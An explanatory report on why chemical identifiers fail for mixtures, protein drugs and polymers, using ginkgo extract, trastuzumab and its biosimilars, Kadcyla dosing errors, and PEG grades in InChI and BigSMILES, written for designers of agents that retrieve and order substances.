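*The Next Frontier of Environmental Unknowns* notes that different substances can share both a name and a CAS number, so registry numbers don't always resolve the ambiguity. Some entries in ECHA's database have useless names, such as "the substance is UVCB". The review also cites a study of 155 UVCB registrations. On average, in 49% of them, the material used for environmental toxicity tests did not match the registered substance. An agent could therefore find the right registration and still retrieve toxicity data for a different material.

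Converting UVCBs into structure strings works for only a minority of them. *Cheminformatics of Unknown, Variable, Complex, and Biological (UVCB) substances*, a coding project by the GitHub user ninasachdev, tried to generate MInChIs from three files of 150 substances each. The program produced strings for 26, 36 and 6 substances, about 15% of the total, according to the copy of the project page on Ecosyste.ms, an index of scientific software. The data contained at most one InChI for each substance, so even these strings did not list the components separately.

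Generating a string for a mixture can be worse than failing to generate one. For example, "Alcohols, C9-11" is a mixture of alcohols with nine to eleven carbon atoms, but the string generated for it represents only decanol, which has ten. The string is well formed, and a database search with it would return a real record for the wrong substance.

### A ginkgo leaf extract

Extracts of ginkgo leaves, which people take for memory problems, show how much detail a useful description needs. European standards for medicines define a refined dry extract roughly as follows:

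| Part of the description | Value |
|---|---|
| Species | *Ginkgo biloba* |
| Plant part | Leaf |
| Solvent | Acetone, 60% by mass, in water |
| Extraction ratio | 35–67 to 1 |
| Flavonoids | 22–27% |
| Ginkgolides A, B and C | 2.8–3.4% in total |
| Bilobalide | 2.6–3.2% |
| Ginkgolic acids | No more than 5 parts per million |

Each line excludes something that the others would allow. Ginkgo seeds can cause seizures in people who eat many of them, so naming the species alone is not enough. A tea made from the leaves comes from the right species and part, but water dissolves a different mix of compounds than aqueous acetone does. The ratio means that manufacturers use 35 to 67 kg of dried leaves to make 1 kg of extract, but not every constituent is 35 to 67 times as concentrated, because the solvent leaves some compounds behind and refining removes others.

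Analysts measure the flavonoids, ginkgolides and bilobalide as marker compounds to check that a batch is consistent. These markers make up only about 27–34% of the extract, so two batches could match on every marker and still differ in the rest. A dishonest supplier could also reach the required flavonoid content by adding cheap flavonoids from another plant. *The NORMAN Suspect List Exchange (NORMAN-SLE)*, a collection of lists for finding pollutants, suggests using marker compounds to help evaluate UVCBs that have no InChI. Finding a marker is useful evidence that such a substance is present, but doesn't establish the substance's identity.

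An agent that can't find a structure for the extract might use the identifier of its best-known constituent instead. It might choose ginkgolide B, which has a definite structure, a CAS number and an InChI. The identifier would pass every test, but the order would be for a different substance. A 120 mg dose of the extract contains at most about 4.1 mg of the three ginkgolides combined (120 × 0.034), so 120 mg of pure ginkgolide B would supply at least 29 times as much ginkgolide and none of the flavonoids. A toxicity search for ginkgolide B would also miss the effects of the extract's ginkgolic acids, which the standard restricts.

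Replacing the full description with "*Ginkgo biloba* extract" is also risky, because that identifier covers the tea, the refined extract and many products in between.

### What can a program compare?

*The Next Frontier of Environmental Unknowns* proposes five levels of information about each constituent of a UVCB. At the first, the constituent has one definite structure, and software can calculate its identifiers and search for it. At the second, it is a set of related structures that software can list in full. At the third, chemists know something about the molecules, such as a repeating unit or the starting materials of a reaction, but can't produce a manageable list of structures. At the fourth, the constituent has only an official definition or code, often because it comes from a living thing. The fifth level is plain text, which software can search by keyword but probably only a specialist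 can interpret.

An agent can apply only part of this scheme on its own. A program can compare structures, numbers and codes, and it can compare words if both records take them from the same controlled list. It can't decide whether a difference between two records matters unless someone has already set a limit. The division below is an inference from the formats and naming rules above, and no experiment has measured how reliably an agent makes these comparisons.

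| Description | What a program can compare | What needs human judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Mixfile or MInChI | Component structures, amounts and units | Whether a different solvent, grade or unknown remainder matters |
| Product code for a medicine | The code, the form and the dose limits | Whether one product can replace another |
| Species and plant part | Latin names, with a list of synonyms, and standard terms for parts | Whether a variety or growing region matters |
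| Solvent and extraction ratio | Solvent names, percentages and ranges | Whether a different process yields an equivalent extract |
| Marker compounds | Measured amounts against stated ranges | Whether the unmeasured remainder is similar enough |
| Source-and-process name | Exact text, registry number and carbon range | Whether two differently worded processes are the same |

Two cases from the same review show why the judgements in the last column need evidence about the particular substance. Researchers compared samples of the solvent White Spirit from several years and regions and found some variation in its hydrocarbons. They concluded that its technical properties and toxic effects had not substantially changed, so older test results still applied. By contrast, the *Ginkgo biloba* extracts were not similar enough for toxicity data on the tested reference extract to apply automatically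 to the others, although all came from one species.

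## What identifies a protein drug or a biosimilar?

A protein drug is also a mixture, even when its label names a single substance. Its active molecules share an amino-acid sequence, the order of the building blocks in their chains, but differ in the sugars and other groups attached to them. *InChI's core value in the ecology of life science data standards*, a talk by an FDA scientist and an outside data specialist (Borodina and Schadow), therefore treats proteins as mixtures of different molecules, not simply as very large molecules.

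An InChI describes one exact structure, and no single structure describes every molecule in a vial of adalimumab (Humira), an antibody that treats rheumatoid arthritis. Bolton uses adalimumab as an example in *Large molecules, variability, and more…*. It has two light chains of 214 amino acids and two heavy chains of 451, and its formula, C6428H9912N1694O1987S46, adds up to just over 20,000 atoms. InChI can handle about 32,000 atoms, so size alone wouldn't rule out a structure string.

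### What the sequence leaves out

Two units of the amino acid cysteine can join through their sulfur atoms to form a disulfide bond, which holds a protein in shape. Insulin has six cysteines, which could pair up in 15 ways (5 × 3 × 1). Only one of these gives the natural hormone, and the sequence doesn't show which.

Living cells also attach sugar chains to many proteins, a process called glycosylation. A typical antibody has one sugar chain on each of its two heavy chains, and the cells don't attach the same one every time. If ten kinds of sugar chain can occur on each heavy chain, a single sequence gives 55 different antibodies, ten with matching sugar chains and 45 with two different ones. Some of these differences affect how the drug works. For example, antibodies whose sugar chains lack fucose bind more strongly to the immune cells that kill tumour cells.

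The sugars depend on the cell line and its growing conditions, so a protein drug's identity depends partly on its manufacturing process, which can change. Scientists at Samsung Bioepis, which makes a biosimilar of the breast cancer drug trastuzumab (Herceptin), tested Herceptin batches with different expiry dates. Some later batches had different sugar chains and weaker cell-killing activity in laboratory tests, although the drug's name, sequence and registry codes had not changed.

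Regulators expect such changes. In October 2026 the FDA issued final guidance on what companies should submit when they change the manufacturing process of a licensed biosimilar, according to Legal 500's *FDA Finalizes Q&A Guidance On Postapproval Manufacturing Changes* (2026). The guidance follows an international guideline under which the product must be comparable before and after the change but need not be identical. A product can therefore keep its name through several changes to its manufacturing process.

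### Registering and writing down a protein

The FDA's 2024 guide to its substance registry defines a protein as a molecule of more than 40 amino acids. To register one, a company must supply one reference, one name and the sequence of each chain. Registrants usually add the disulfide bonds and the positions of the sugars, but the type of glycosylation is optional. An agent may therefore find little besides the sequence to compare in a protein's record.

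The registry's sequence search can also return near matches. Its default similarity cutoff is 0.9, though the FDA recommends 0.98. If the cutoff is the share of identical positions, an antibody heavy chain of 451 amino acids could differ at up to 45 positions and still match at 0.9, compared with nine at 0.98. The heavy-chain loops that recognise the drug's target contain only about 30 amino acids, so a search at the default cutoff could return an antibody against a different target.

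Borodina and Schadow describe a stricter comparison using a hash of the whole definition, much like an InChIKey. The program puts the chains in alphabetical order, replaces each modified amino acid with an X, and lists the modifications. They acknowledge that the developers made some ad hoc decisions, and argue that only several independently written programs could prove the method robust. They also advise against extending InChI to proteins, but Bolton, of the US National Library of Medicine, would extend it because the existing formats for large molecules lack a shared rule for producing one canonical string and one key.

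One of those formats is HELM, the Hierarchical Editing Language for Macromolecules, which Pfizer developed and the Pistoia Alliance, an industry group, maintains. HELM describes a large molecule as chains of named units, and then lists the bonds between the chains. Two short chains joined by a disulfide bond look like this:

`PEPTIDE1{A.C.G}|PEPTIDE2{G.C.A}$PEPTIDE1,PEPTIDE2,2:R3-2:R3$$$V2.0`

The braces contain the amino acids, where `C` is cysteine. The part after the first `$` records a bond that links the second amino acid of one chain to the second amino acid of the other through their side chains (`R3`). The remaining fields hold groupings and notes, both empty here, and the version. The writer may list the chains in either order, so software has to put the chains in each string into a standard order before comparing two strings.

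HELM can also represent attached drugs, and an extended version can represent some kinds of uncertainty. Bolton lists cases such as a unit that may be one of several, a bond to a known type of amino acid at an unknown position, and an average number of attachments. The extended version therefore suits antibodies with drugs attached at random positions. But HELM doesn't record the manufacturer, the process, the batch or how the protein folds, so two biosimilars of one drug could have the same HELM string. It also relies on a library to define each unit, and two organisations' libraries may define an unusual unit's abbreviation differently.

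### The trastuzumab family

Trastuzumab is an antibody that binds to HER2, a protein found in large amounts on some breast cancers. Two other drugs, Kadcyla and Enhertu, consist of the same antibody with a cell-killing drug attached. Kadcyla has an average of 3.5 molecules of a toxin called DM1 per antibody, bound to the amino acid lysine. Enhertu has about eight molecules of a different toxin, bound to cysteine. All three treat HER2-positive breast cancer, so checking the diagnosis often won't reveal that one has been swapped for another.

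| Brand | US generic name | UNII | CAS number | Breast cancer dose, every 3 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Herceptin | trastuzumab | `P188ANX8CK` | `180288-69-1` | 8 mg/kg, then 6 mg/kg |
| Kadcyla | ado-trastuzumab emtansine | `SE2KH7T06F` | `1018448-65-1` | 3.6 mg/kg |
| Enhertu | fam-trastuzumab deruxtecan-nxki | `5384HK7574` | `1826843-81-5` | 5.4 mg/kg |

There are also several biosimilars of Herceptin. A biosimilar is a biological medicine that regulators have approved as highly similar to an existing one, the reference product, with no clinically meaningful differences. In the United States, a biosimilar's generic name ends in four meaningless letters. Highmark, a US health insurer, lists six of these endings for trastuzumab: -anns (Kanjinti), -dkst (Ogivri), -dttb (Ontruzant), -pkrb (Herzuma), -qyyp (Trazimera) and -strf (Hercessi).

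The UNII doesn't distinguish these biosimilars from Herceptin. NCATS's *TRASTUZUMAB-DKST*, the registry entry for Ogivri, lists trastuzumab's UNII and Ogivri's own longer code, `P188ANX8CK-DKST-01`. The registry classes Ogivri as a "sub-concept" of a substance, not as a substance. Software that keeps only the ten characters of the UNII drops the suffix that identifies Ogivri. The entry's "non-approved" status can also mislead, because it refers to the registry record and not to the medicine, which the FDA approved in 2017.

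RxNorm separates biosimilars at a finer level. NLM Technical Bulletin's *RxNorm December 2017 Release* (2017) lists infliximab, an antibody for inflammatory diseases, as an "ingredient" (code 191831) and infliximab-abda as a "precise ingredient" (1927283). The branded injection, Renflexis, has a third code (1927290). The trastuzumab biosimilars follow the same pattern. NDCList's *Trazimera 420 mg in 20 mL Injectable Solution*, a copy of RxNorm data, gives the product code as 2280737, but its active-ingredient field contains 224905, the code for plain trastuzumab. The suffix appears only in the description of the strength, so an agent that copied the active-ingredient code would not identify the product.

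The table shows whether each identifier separates the two products in a pair.

| Pair | Sequence | UNII or RxNorm ingredient | US generic name | Product code or brand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Herceptin and Kadcyla | No | Yes | Yes, if complete | Yes |
| Kadcyla and Enhertu | No | Yes | Yes, if complete | Yes |
| Herceptin and Ogivri | No | No | Only if the suffix is present | Yes |
| Ogivri and Trazimera | No | No | Only if both suffixes are present | Yes |
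| Two batches of Ogivri | No | No | No | No |

Only the batch number separates the last pair.

A suffix doesn't always mark a biosimilar. NDCList's *Trastuzumab-oysk* is RxNorm's entry for a precise ingredient whose name looks as if it belongs in the list above. The ingredient comes from Herceptin Hylecta, officially named "trastuzumab and hyaluronidase-oysk", which combines the original manufacturer's antibody with an enzyme that lets nurses inject it under the skin. The dose is 600 mg whatever the patient's weight, and it must not go into a vein. An agent that assumed "trastuzumab plus four letters" meant a biosimilar of the infusion would get the dose calculation and the route wrong.

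### The Kadcyla mix-up

The FDA (2013) reported in a safety warning that four patients in Kadcyla's clinical trials were mistakenly given 6 mg/kg of Kadcyla instead of 6 mg/kg of Herceptin, two-thirds more than Kadcyla's maximum dose of 3.6 mg/kg. Kadcyla's generic name at the time was "trastuzumab emtansine". According to Pink Sheet's *Ado-Over*, one source of the errors was computer menus that listed drugs by generic name, which put the two drugs next to each other.

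The FDA responded by requiring the prefix "ado-", which has no meaning but moves Kadcyla's generic name from T to A in an alphabetical menu. Some drug references, ordering systems and health records still used the older name, which dated from 2009 and lacked the prefix. National Alert Network's *Confusion regarding the generic name of the HER2-targeted drug KADCYLA (ado-trastuzumab emtansine)* (2013) warned about the confusion within two months of the drug's approval. The FDA asked hospitals to correct their systems by hand and to write both the brand and the generic name on orders. It also warned that an automatic update from a drug-information publisher could reverse the correction.

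Between the approval in February 2013 and May of that year, the FDA received no reports of such a mix-up. Ten weeks is too short a time to show that the prefix works, particularly when many systems didn't use it.

Other countries chose different remedies. Singapore kept the name without the prefix. A notice from its medicines regulator, HSA's *Potential risk for medication error between Kadcyla® (trastuzumab emtansine) and Herceptin® (trastuzumab)* (2014), describes different pack colours and warnings in the package insert. In Canada, hospitals and other organisations adopted various local solutions. In *Kadcyla and Herceptin* (2014), ISMP Canada regretted this as "the loss of a global naming solution".

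An identifier check would catch this mix-up if the agent started from the full name, because Herceptin and Kadcyla have different UNIIs. If a system had already shortened "trastuzumab emtansine" to "trastuzumab", the lookup would return a genuine code for the wrong drug. A dose limit helps mainly when Kadcyla is given in place of Herceptin. An order for 6 mg/kg exceeds Kadcyla's maximum, so a program could stop the error that occurred in the trials. In the reverse case, a patient due 3.6 mg/kg of Kadcyla would get 3.6 mg/kg of Herceptin, which is below Herceptin's usual dose and would pass any test for an overdose. Enhertu is harder to protect with a dose limit because its dose for stomach cancer is 6.4 mg/kg, so a single maximum for the drug would allow someone to give it at Herceptin's 6 mg/kg.

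### Why the FDA adds four letters

The FDA set out the suffix system in *Nonproprietary Naming of Biological Products* (2017). It wanted to trace side effects to a particular manufacturer and to stop pharmacists from swapping biological products by accident. Generic versions of a small-molecule drug share a name, and pharmacists can usually swap them freely. Pharmacists might assume the same of two biological products with one name, although the products may have different approved uses, routes of administration or injection devices.

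Each suffix must have four lowercase letters, at least three of them different, and must not resemble the manufacturer's name, a drug name or a medical abbreviation. The FDA chose a suffix over a prefix so that related products would stay together in electronic lists. For Kadcyla, by contrast, it needed to separate the drug from trastuzumab.

The suffixes have no check digit, but -oysk and the six biosimilar suffixes for trastuzumab all happen to differ from one another in at least three of their four positions. A typing error that changes one or two letters therefore can't turn one of these suffixes into another, and an agent with the official list would detect it.

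Without a suffix, "trastuzumab" is both Herceptin's official US name and the name people use for the whole group, so an agent can't tell whether an order for it is for the original brand or any version.

The FDA had planned to prevent this by adding suffixes to older products too. It dropped that plan in a 2019 draft update, *Nonproprietary Naming of Biological Products*, to avoid burdening companies and health systems and confusing doctors and patients. The change weakened one of the agency's own arguments, since it had warned in 2017 that people might think biosimilars inferior to the reference product if only biosimilars had suffixes. For trastuzumab, only the biosimilars now have suffixes, although new original products do get them.

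### The case against suffixes

The dispute over names began before the naming system existed, and each side took the position that suited its business. According to the FDA's (2017) reply to petitions, the Generic Pharmaceutical Association and Novartis, whose Sandoz division makes biosimilars, wanted biosimilars to share the reference product's name. Johnson & Johnson, which sells original biological drugs, wanted names that were similar but distinguishable.

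Groups without products to sell also disagreed about suffixes. Medical societies and patient organisations mostly supported them as a safety measure, while insurers and pharmacists objected to the extra complexity and the cost of changing their databases, according to Citeline's *FDA Biosimilar Naming Proposal Pits Providers, Patients Against Insurers, Pharmacies*. Biosimilar makers later complained that the policy differed from those in other major markets, as Citeline's *FDA Sticks To Its Guns On Biosimilar Naming* reported.

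Some critics accepted suffixes but wanted them to be meaningful. The first US biosimilar, Sandoz's Zarxio, is named filgrastim-sndz, with a suffix that resembles the manufacturer's name. RAPS's *Non Proprietary Naming of Biologics and Biosimilar* reported strong opposition to meaningless letters and a plan to rename Zarxio filgrastim-bflm, which the FDA never carried out. Meaningful suffixes would be easier to remember, but they could become misleading if another company bought the product.

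The FDA's case for suffixes depends on what people record, because brand names and National Drug Codes (NDCs), the US product codes, already distinguish the products. The FDA says that reports of side effects often omit both, that billing and patient records often lack the NDC, and that many health systems order by generic name. Its 2017 guidance gave no figures for any of this and no count of accidental swaps between biosimilars. The Kadcyla errors are evidence that similar names can cause harm, but they involved two different drugs, whereas the FDA approves a biosimilar only if it finds no clinically meaningful difference from the original. A benefit from suffixes for biosimilars is therefore plausible, but this evidence doesn't measure it.

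Records like those kept for vaccines are a possible alternative to suffixes. US law requires anyone who gives certain vaccines to record the manufacturer and lot number. Given such systems, the FDA was reconsidering in 2019 whether vaccines needed suffixes. If hospitals recorded the same details for every biological drug, a suffix would add little to side-effect reporting.

### Europe and the World Health Organization

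In Europe, a biosimilar shares the reference product's international generic name, and EU law requires member states to identify a biological medicine in a side-effect report by its brand name and batch number. This approach, which Center for Biosimilars' *Alphabet Soup* contrasts with the FDA's, needs no new names and identifies the batch, which a suffix can't do. However, it depends on someone copying the batch number from the package, and a report that gives only the generic name doesn't identify the manufacturer.

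The World Health Organization, which assigns international generic names, proposed a compromise called the biological qualifier. Countries could have used this separate code of four random consonants and two optional check digits alongside the generic name without changing it. The check digits would have let software detect many typing errors without a list of valid codes, which isn't possible with the FDA's suffix. Regulators in different countries could also have shared the same code. In late 2017, about nine months after the FDA's guidance, the WHO shelved the plan "at least for now", according to Pink Sheet's *Biologics Naming*.

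### What changed in 2025 and 2026

Recent US reforms concern the evidence for biosimilars and the rules for substituting them, and have not changed the suffixes. In April 2026 the FDA still listed the 2017 naming guidance as final and described the 2019 update as a draft.

An "interchangeable" biosimilar is one that a pharmacist may supply in place of the reference product without asking the prescriber, subject to state law. Under current law, its maker must meet a further standard on the risk of switching between the two products. In October 2025 the FDA announced plans to make this status easier to obtain and proposed dropping many of the clinical trials that compare how well a biosimilar and its reference product work (Jones Day, *FDA Biosimilar Playbook*, 2025). FDA draft guidance from March 2026 would also reduce studies of how the body absorbs and clears a biosimilar (Goodwin, *FDA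 Issues Draft Guidance Further Streamlining Biosimilar Development*, 2026).

The FDA has since proposed a larger change, an amendment to the law that would make every approved biosimilar count as interchangeable with its reference product (Mondaq, *FDA Releases Congressional Justification For FY 2027 Budget*). In a September 2026 draft strategy on interchangeable biosimilars, the agency also observed that laboratory analysis is more likely than clinical data to reveal differences between products (Nellesen, 2026, *How Analytical Advances Reshape Biologic Patent Strategy*). Manufacturers' groups have asked Congress to align the US definition with those of other regulators (RAPS, *Manufacturers seek more alignment, consistency in FDA biosimilar, interchangable strategy document*).

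Even if the law changed, the FDA would still have a reason to keep suffixes. It considered letting interchangeable products share the reference product's suffix in its 2019 draft, but rejected the idea because investigators would need to know which product a patient had received.

### Substance, product and batch

The level at which an agent should identify a drug depends on the task. The division below is inferred from the codes and rules above, because no study has tested an agent on these drugs.

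A doctor who chooses a treatment is choosing a substance, so the UNII or the RxNorm ingredient is enough to distinguish trastuzumab from the two drugs that link it to a toxin. The order needs a product code, because the substance code doesn't specify the route, the device or the manufacturer. If the doctor will accept any trastuzumab infusion, the doctor should state that in the order so the agent doesn't have to guess what a missing suffix means.

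To check a substitution, the agent needs both product codes and needs to know whether the law currently allows one product to be substituted for the other. A shared UNII doesn't establish this. The FDA's Purple Book lists which biosimilars are interchangeable with which reference product, and state law adds conditions. Interchangeability applies only between a biosimilar and its reference product, so two biosimilars that are each interchangeable with Herceptin are not automatically interchangeable with each other. If Congress adopted the FDA's proposal, the status of many products would change without any change to their codes. An agent should therefore look up the status each time and not rely on a stored copy or a model's memory.

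Side-effect reports need to identify the product and the batch. Around 2000, doctors saw a rise in a severe form of anaemia among patients taking Eprex, a brand of epoetin alfa sold outside the United States. The cases followed a change in the drug's formulation. A report that named only epoetin alfa wouldn't have distinguished Eprex from other brands, and one without a batch number couldn't have shown which formulation the patient had received.

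The agent has to get the batch number from the package, not from a registry or the order, because nobody knows which vial the patient will get until a pharmacist or nurse picks it up. The barcode on most US and European prescription medicines now includes the batch number. Different companies can use the same number, so the agent should store it with the product code. If nobody scanned the package, the agent should leave the field blank, because a batch number taken from the pharmacy's current stock could lead investigators to the wrong vials.

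## What identifies a polymer?

The molecules of most synthetic polymers vary in length, unlike the heavy chains of trastuzumab. Each polymer molecule is a long chain that repeats a small group of atoms, called the repeat unit, and the number of repeats varies. In polyethylene glycol (PEG), an ingredient of laxatives, eye drops and cosmetics, the repeat unit is –CH2–CH2–O–. A bottle of PEG contains chains of many lengths, so no single structure describes its contents.

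Each chain also has an end group at either end. Ordinary PEG has a hydroxyl group (OH) at both ends, and the atoms left over after counting the repeat units add up to one molecule of water. A chain of *n* units therefore has the molecular weight

M = 18.02 + 44.05*n*

The number in a name such as PEG 400 is an average molecular weight. It corresponds to an average of about 9 repeating units per chain for PEG 400 and about 76 for PEG 3350.

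| | PEG 400 | PEG 3350 |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of units | 9 | 76 |
| Form at room temperature | Thick, clear liquid | Waxy white solid, usually a powder |
| Typical uses | Solvent in soft capsules, lubricant in eye drops | Laxative, bowel cleansing before a colonoscopy |
| CAS number | `25322-68-3` | `25322-68-3` |
| UNII | `B697894SGQ` | `G2M7P15E5P` |

Only the UNII distinguishes PEG 3350 from PEG 400, even though the body handles them differently. PEG 3350 works as a laxative because it stays in the gut and holds water there, whereas the body absorbs a good part of the shorter chains in PEG 400.

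### Average weight and dispersity

Chemists use two averages of chain weight. The number average, Mn, is the total weight of the chains divided by the number of chains. The weight average, Mw, counts each chain in proportion to its weight, so longer chains influence it more. The ratio Mw ÷ Mn is the dispersity, which is 1 if all the chains have the same length and rises as the lengths vary more.

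Suppose a sample contains equal numbers of chains with 5 and 13 units, which weigh 238.27 and 590.67. Then

Mn = (238.27 + 590.67) ÷ 2 = 414.47

Mw = (238.27² + 590.67²) ÷ (238.27 + 590.67) = 489.4

and the dispersity is 1.18. A sample in which every chain had 9 units would have the same Mn but a dispersity of 1. It would also be a different kind of substance, a single compound called nonaethylene glycol, with an ordinary InChI. *CGsmiles*, a notation for large molecules, can write out long chains of this defined kind, but the paper notes that many polymers have no well-defined structure. An agent that needed a structure for PEG 400 might settle on nonaethylene glycol and order an expensive purified chemical in place of a common solvent.

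A request has to state which average molecular weight it uses. At a dispersity of 2, which is normal for many plastics, Mw is twice Mn, so "molecular weight 100,000" could describe two quite different materials.

The numbers in PEG names can also cause confusion. PEG 400 and PEG 4000 differ by one zero, but only PEG 4000 is a solid. Cosmetic labels count repeat units instead of molecular weight, so "PEG-8" on a face cream is PEG 400, and "PEG-75" is roughly PEG 3350. The numbers are also approximate. For grades between 1,000 and 7,000, the US pharmacopoeia allows the measured average to differ from the label by up to 10%. The range is 3,015 to 3,685 for PEG 3350 and 3,600 to 4,400 for PEG 4000, so a batch that measures 3,650 could be labeled as either.

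### A polymer InChI that shares its skeleton with a toxic gas

The InChI Trust has extended InChI with an experimental option for polymers. Sayle (2017), in *Digital chemical representations*, questioned whether this amounted to real support. His slides give the following string, shortened here at the dots, for a polymer with PEG's repeat unit:

`InChI=1B/C2H4O/c1-2-3-1/h1-2H2/z101-1-3(…)`

The `B` marks a beta feature. The formula, connections and hydrogens follow as in any InChI, and the `z` layer lists the atoms of the repeat unit and the bonds between them. The connections, `c1-2-3-1`, return to atom 1, so they describe a ring, although PEG is a chain.

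The ring is probably there to solve a problem called frame shift. A long chain of –CH2–CH2–O– has no natural starting point, so one chemist may put the brackets around CH2–CH2–O and another around O–CH2–CH2. Joining the ends of the unit produces the same ring either way. But that ring is also the structure of ethylene oxide, the flammable and carcinogenic gas from which manufacturers make PEG.

If a chemist writes PEG's repeat unit twice, as C4H8O2, the ring becomes 1,4-dioxane, a solvent the EPA considers likely to cause cancer. The InChIKeys show both overlaps.

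| Structure | InChIKey |
|---|---|
| PEG, one unit | `IAYPIBMASNFSPL-GCGQHNKHBA-N` |
| Ethylene oxide | `IAYPIBMASNFSPL-UHFFFAOYSA-N` |
| PEG, unit written twice | `RYHBNJHYFVUHQT-UEXHMUNTBA-N` |
| 1,4-Dioxane | `RYHBNJHYFVUHQT-UHFFFAOYSA-N` |

The first block is the same within each pair because the software computes it from the formula, connections and hydrogens, which are identical. Only the second block reflects the `z` layer.

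Comparing whole keys distinguishes PEG from ethylene oxide, but software often searches on the first block alone to find a molecule regardless of its stereochemistry. An agent might search a public database for the whole PEG key, find nothing because the database holds only standard keys, and then try the first block. It would retrieve the record for ethylene oxide, and could attach the safety data of a carcinogenic gas to a laxative or order the gas. This error is inferred from the keys, not observed. Two simple tests would prevent it. The ninth letter of the second block is `S` in a standard key and `B` in the polymer keys, so a program can avoid shortening any key with a `B` there. It can also compare molecular weights, since ethylene oxide's is only 44.05.

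Specifying the end groups brings back the frame shift, because the unit can no longer close into a ring. Sayle shows three strings for the same chain of glycine units, each with the brackets in a different place and each with a different key. All three keys share their first block with the key for glycylglycine, a small molecule of two glycine units. An agent that compared whole keys would count one polymer as three, and an agent that compared only first blocks would confuse the polymer with glycylglycine.

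In 2019 Bolton still described InChI's polymer support as "fledgling". In his slides, he proposes a placeholder atom, `Zz`, for each open end of a fragment. With these atoms, PEG's unit would have the formula C2H4OZz2, and the first block of its InChIKey would no longer match ethylene oxide's. Version 1.06 of the InChI software, released in December 2020, added placeholder atoms and revised the treatment of polymers, but left polymers outside the standard InChI. Keys from before and after the revision may not match, so an agent that stores a key should also store the software version. Neither version records chain length, so PEG 400 and PEG 3350 have the same key as each other in either version.

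### How BigSMILES describes a polymer

BigSMILES extends SMILES to molecules with a random element. In the 2019 paper that introduced it, Lin, Coley and colleagues, in *BigSMILES*, treat a polymer as a set of possible molecules and describe how to build every member of the set. PEG can be written

`O{[>][<]CCO[>][<]}`

The braces enclose a stochastic object, the part of the molecule whose structure varies. Inside them, `CCO` is the repeat unit, and the symbols in square brackets next to it are bonding descriptors, which control how units join. A `<` can bond only to a `>`, so the carbon end of one unit always bonds to the oxygen end of another. The outermost pair of descriptors connects the chain to its end groups. The `O` before the braces is one hydroxyl group, and the empty space after them stands for a hydrogen atom.

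The other descriptor, `$`, can bond to any other `$`. It is suited to plastics whose units can join in either direction, such as the copolymer of ethylene and butene. Olsen Lab's *The BigSMILES Line Notation* gives this copolymer's string as `{[][$]CC[$],[$]CC(CC)[$][]}`, where the comma separates the two units and the empty brackets leave the end groups unspecified.

End groups can affect how a polymer reacts. Adding one letter to the PEG string gives `CO{[>][<]CCO[>][<]}`, the string for methoxy-PEG, which has a methyl group on one end. Drug makers attach methoxy-PEG to proteins because only its other end can react. Ordinary PEG has two reactive ends and could link two proteins.

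BigSMILES does not record how often each molecule in the set occurs. PEG 400 and PEG 3350 therefore have the same string, as do an ethylene-butene copolymer with 5% butene and one with 50%. Lin and colleagues left this out on purpose, because researchers measure different properties by different methods and often don't measure enough to determine the distribution. Researchers can usually agree, however, on which molecules the chemistry allows.

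The set is also wider than most chemists would expect, because the published rules allow a unit to occur once or not at all. The PEG string gives ethylene glycol, an antifreeze, with one unit and diethylene glycol with two. Diethylene glycol killed more than 100 people in the United States in 1937 after a company used it as the solvent in a liquid medicine. A program that tested only whether a molecule belonged to the set would accept both compounds as PEG.

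Missing details can change the meaning of a BigSMILES string too. Polypropylene has a methyl group on every second carbon of its chain. The plastic is stiff enough for food containers if these groups are arranged regularly in space (isotactic), but soft and sticky if they are arranged randomly (atactic). BigSMILES can describe both forms, but Olsen Lab specifies that a string without stereochemistry means the atactic one. An agent that converted the word "polypropylene" into BigSMILES without specifying stereochemistry would therefore usually describe the wrong material.

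Many prediction programs use a shorter notation, PSMILES, which marks the two ends of the repeat unit with asterisks, as in `[*]CCO[*]` for PEG. It has no place for end groups or chain lengths. Recent work has also shown that the choice of string affects results:

- *polyBERT*, a model that predicts polymer properties, gives a polymer different numerical fingerprints when its PSMILES string changes, so its developers convert every string to a canonical form first.
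- *An open benchmark for machine learning-based polymer property prediction* (2026) did not canonicalise its PSMILES strings, and reports that where the repeat unit begins and ends can affect the predictions.
- *MoleCode unlocks structural intelligence in large language models* (2026) asked language models to count the carbon atoms in polymer chains. They were less accurate with SMILES or PSMILES than with the paper's own format, which spells out the structure. An agent should leave such counting to ordinary code.

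### Canonical strings and chain lengths

One polymer can have many valid BigSMILES strings. For example, `{[>][<]OCC[>][<]}O` is PEG written from the other end. Lin, Rebello and colleagues (2022) developed two ways to reduce these to a single string in *Canonicalizing BigSMILES for Polymers with Defined Backbones*. According to a conference abstract on the work, *Canonicalizing BigSMILES for Polymer Informatics Using Chemical Intuition and State Machines*, the first method depends on the user writing the repeat units according to the monomers that formed them. It produces a readable string, but two users who chose different monomers could presumably get different strings.

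The second method needs only the connections between atoms. It treats the possible chains as a language in which each chain is a word. A finite automaton, an abstract machine that reads a word one symbol at a time, can accept the words in that language and reject all others. For PEG, the automaton has to check little more than whether C, C and O repeat in that order. Many automata can accept the same set of chains, but the smallest one is unique, so the software derives that automaton from whatever string the user supplies and uses it to write the canonical string.

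This covered only linear polymers. This Week In Cheminformatics' *Issue #025* describes a newer paper from the same laboratory that extends the method to branched polymers, using automata that can follow a chain where it splits. Among other additions to BigSMILES, *Extending BigSMILES to Include Topological Bonds* (Sudhakar, Craig and Olsen, 2026) adds a notation for topological interactions in large molecules. The original syntax could not represent these interactions.

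Canonical strings would let an agent recognise two descriptions of PEG as the same polymer. They would also make PEG 400 and PEG 3350 match every time, because the strings don't encode the difference between the grades.

A separate extension, G-BigSMILES, adds the missing distribution of chain weights. *Generative BigSMILES An Extension for Polymer Informatics Computer Simulations and ML AI* (Schneider, Walsh and colleagues, 2023) works through an example with a Schulz-Zimm distribution, a standard curve for this spread. A program can draw random chains from such a description and build a simulated sample. *G-BigSMILES 2.0*, a 2026 conference abstract by Tian, Zaldivar and colleagues, extends this to star-shaped, bottlebrush and highly branched polymers, and reports that the generated samples reproduced the intended statistics. However, *MolPy*, a 2026 toolkit for polymer simulations, describes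 the notation as still evolving and often in need of customised descriptors.

G-BigSMILES was built for designing and simulating polymers, not for identifying delivered samples. If two batches of PEG 3350 have measured average molecular weights of 3,310 and 3,390, their strings will differ, although the pharmacopoeia accepts both batches. Sayle argues that for materials of arbitrary composition, chemists can speak only of similarity and equivalence, not equality. An agent should therefore require an exact match for the repeat unit and end groups, but check the measured values against a permitted range.

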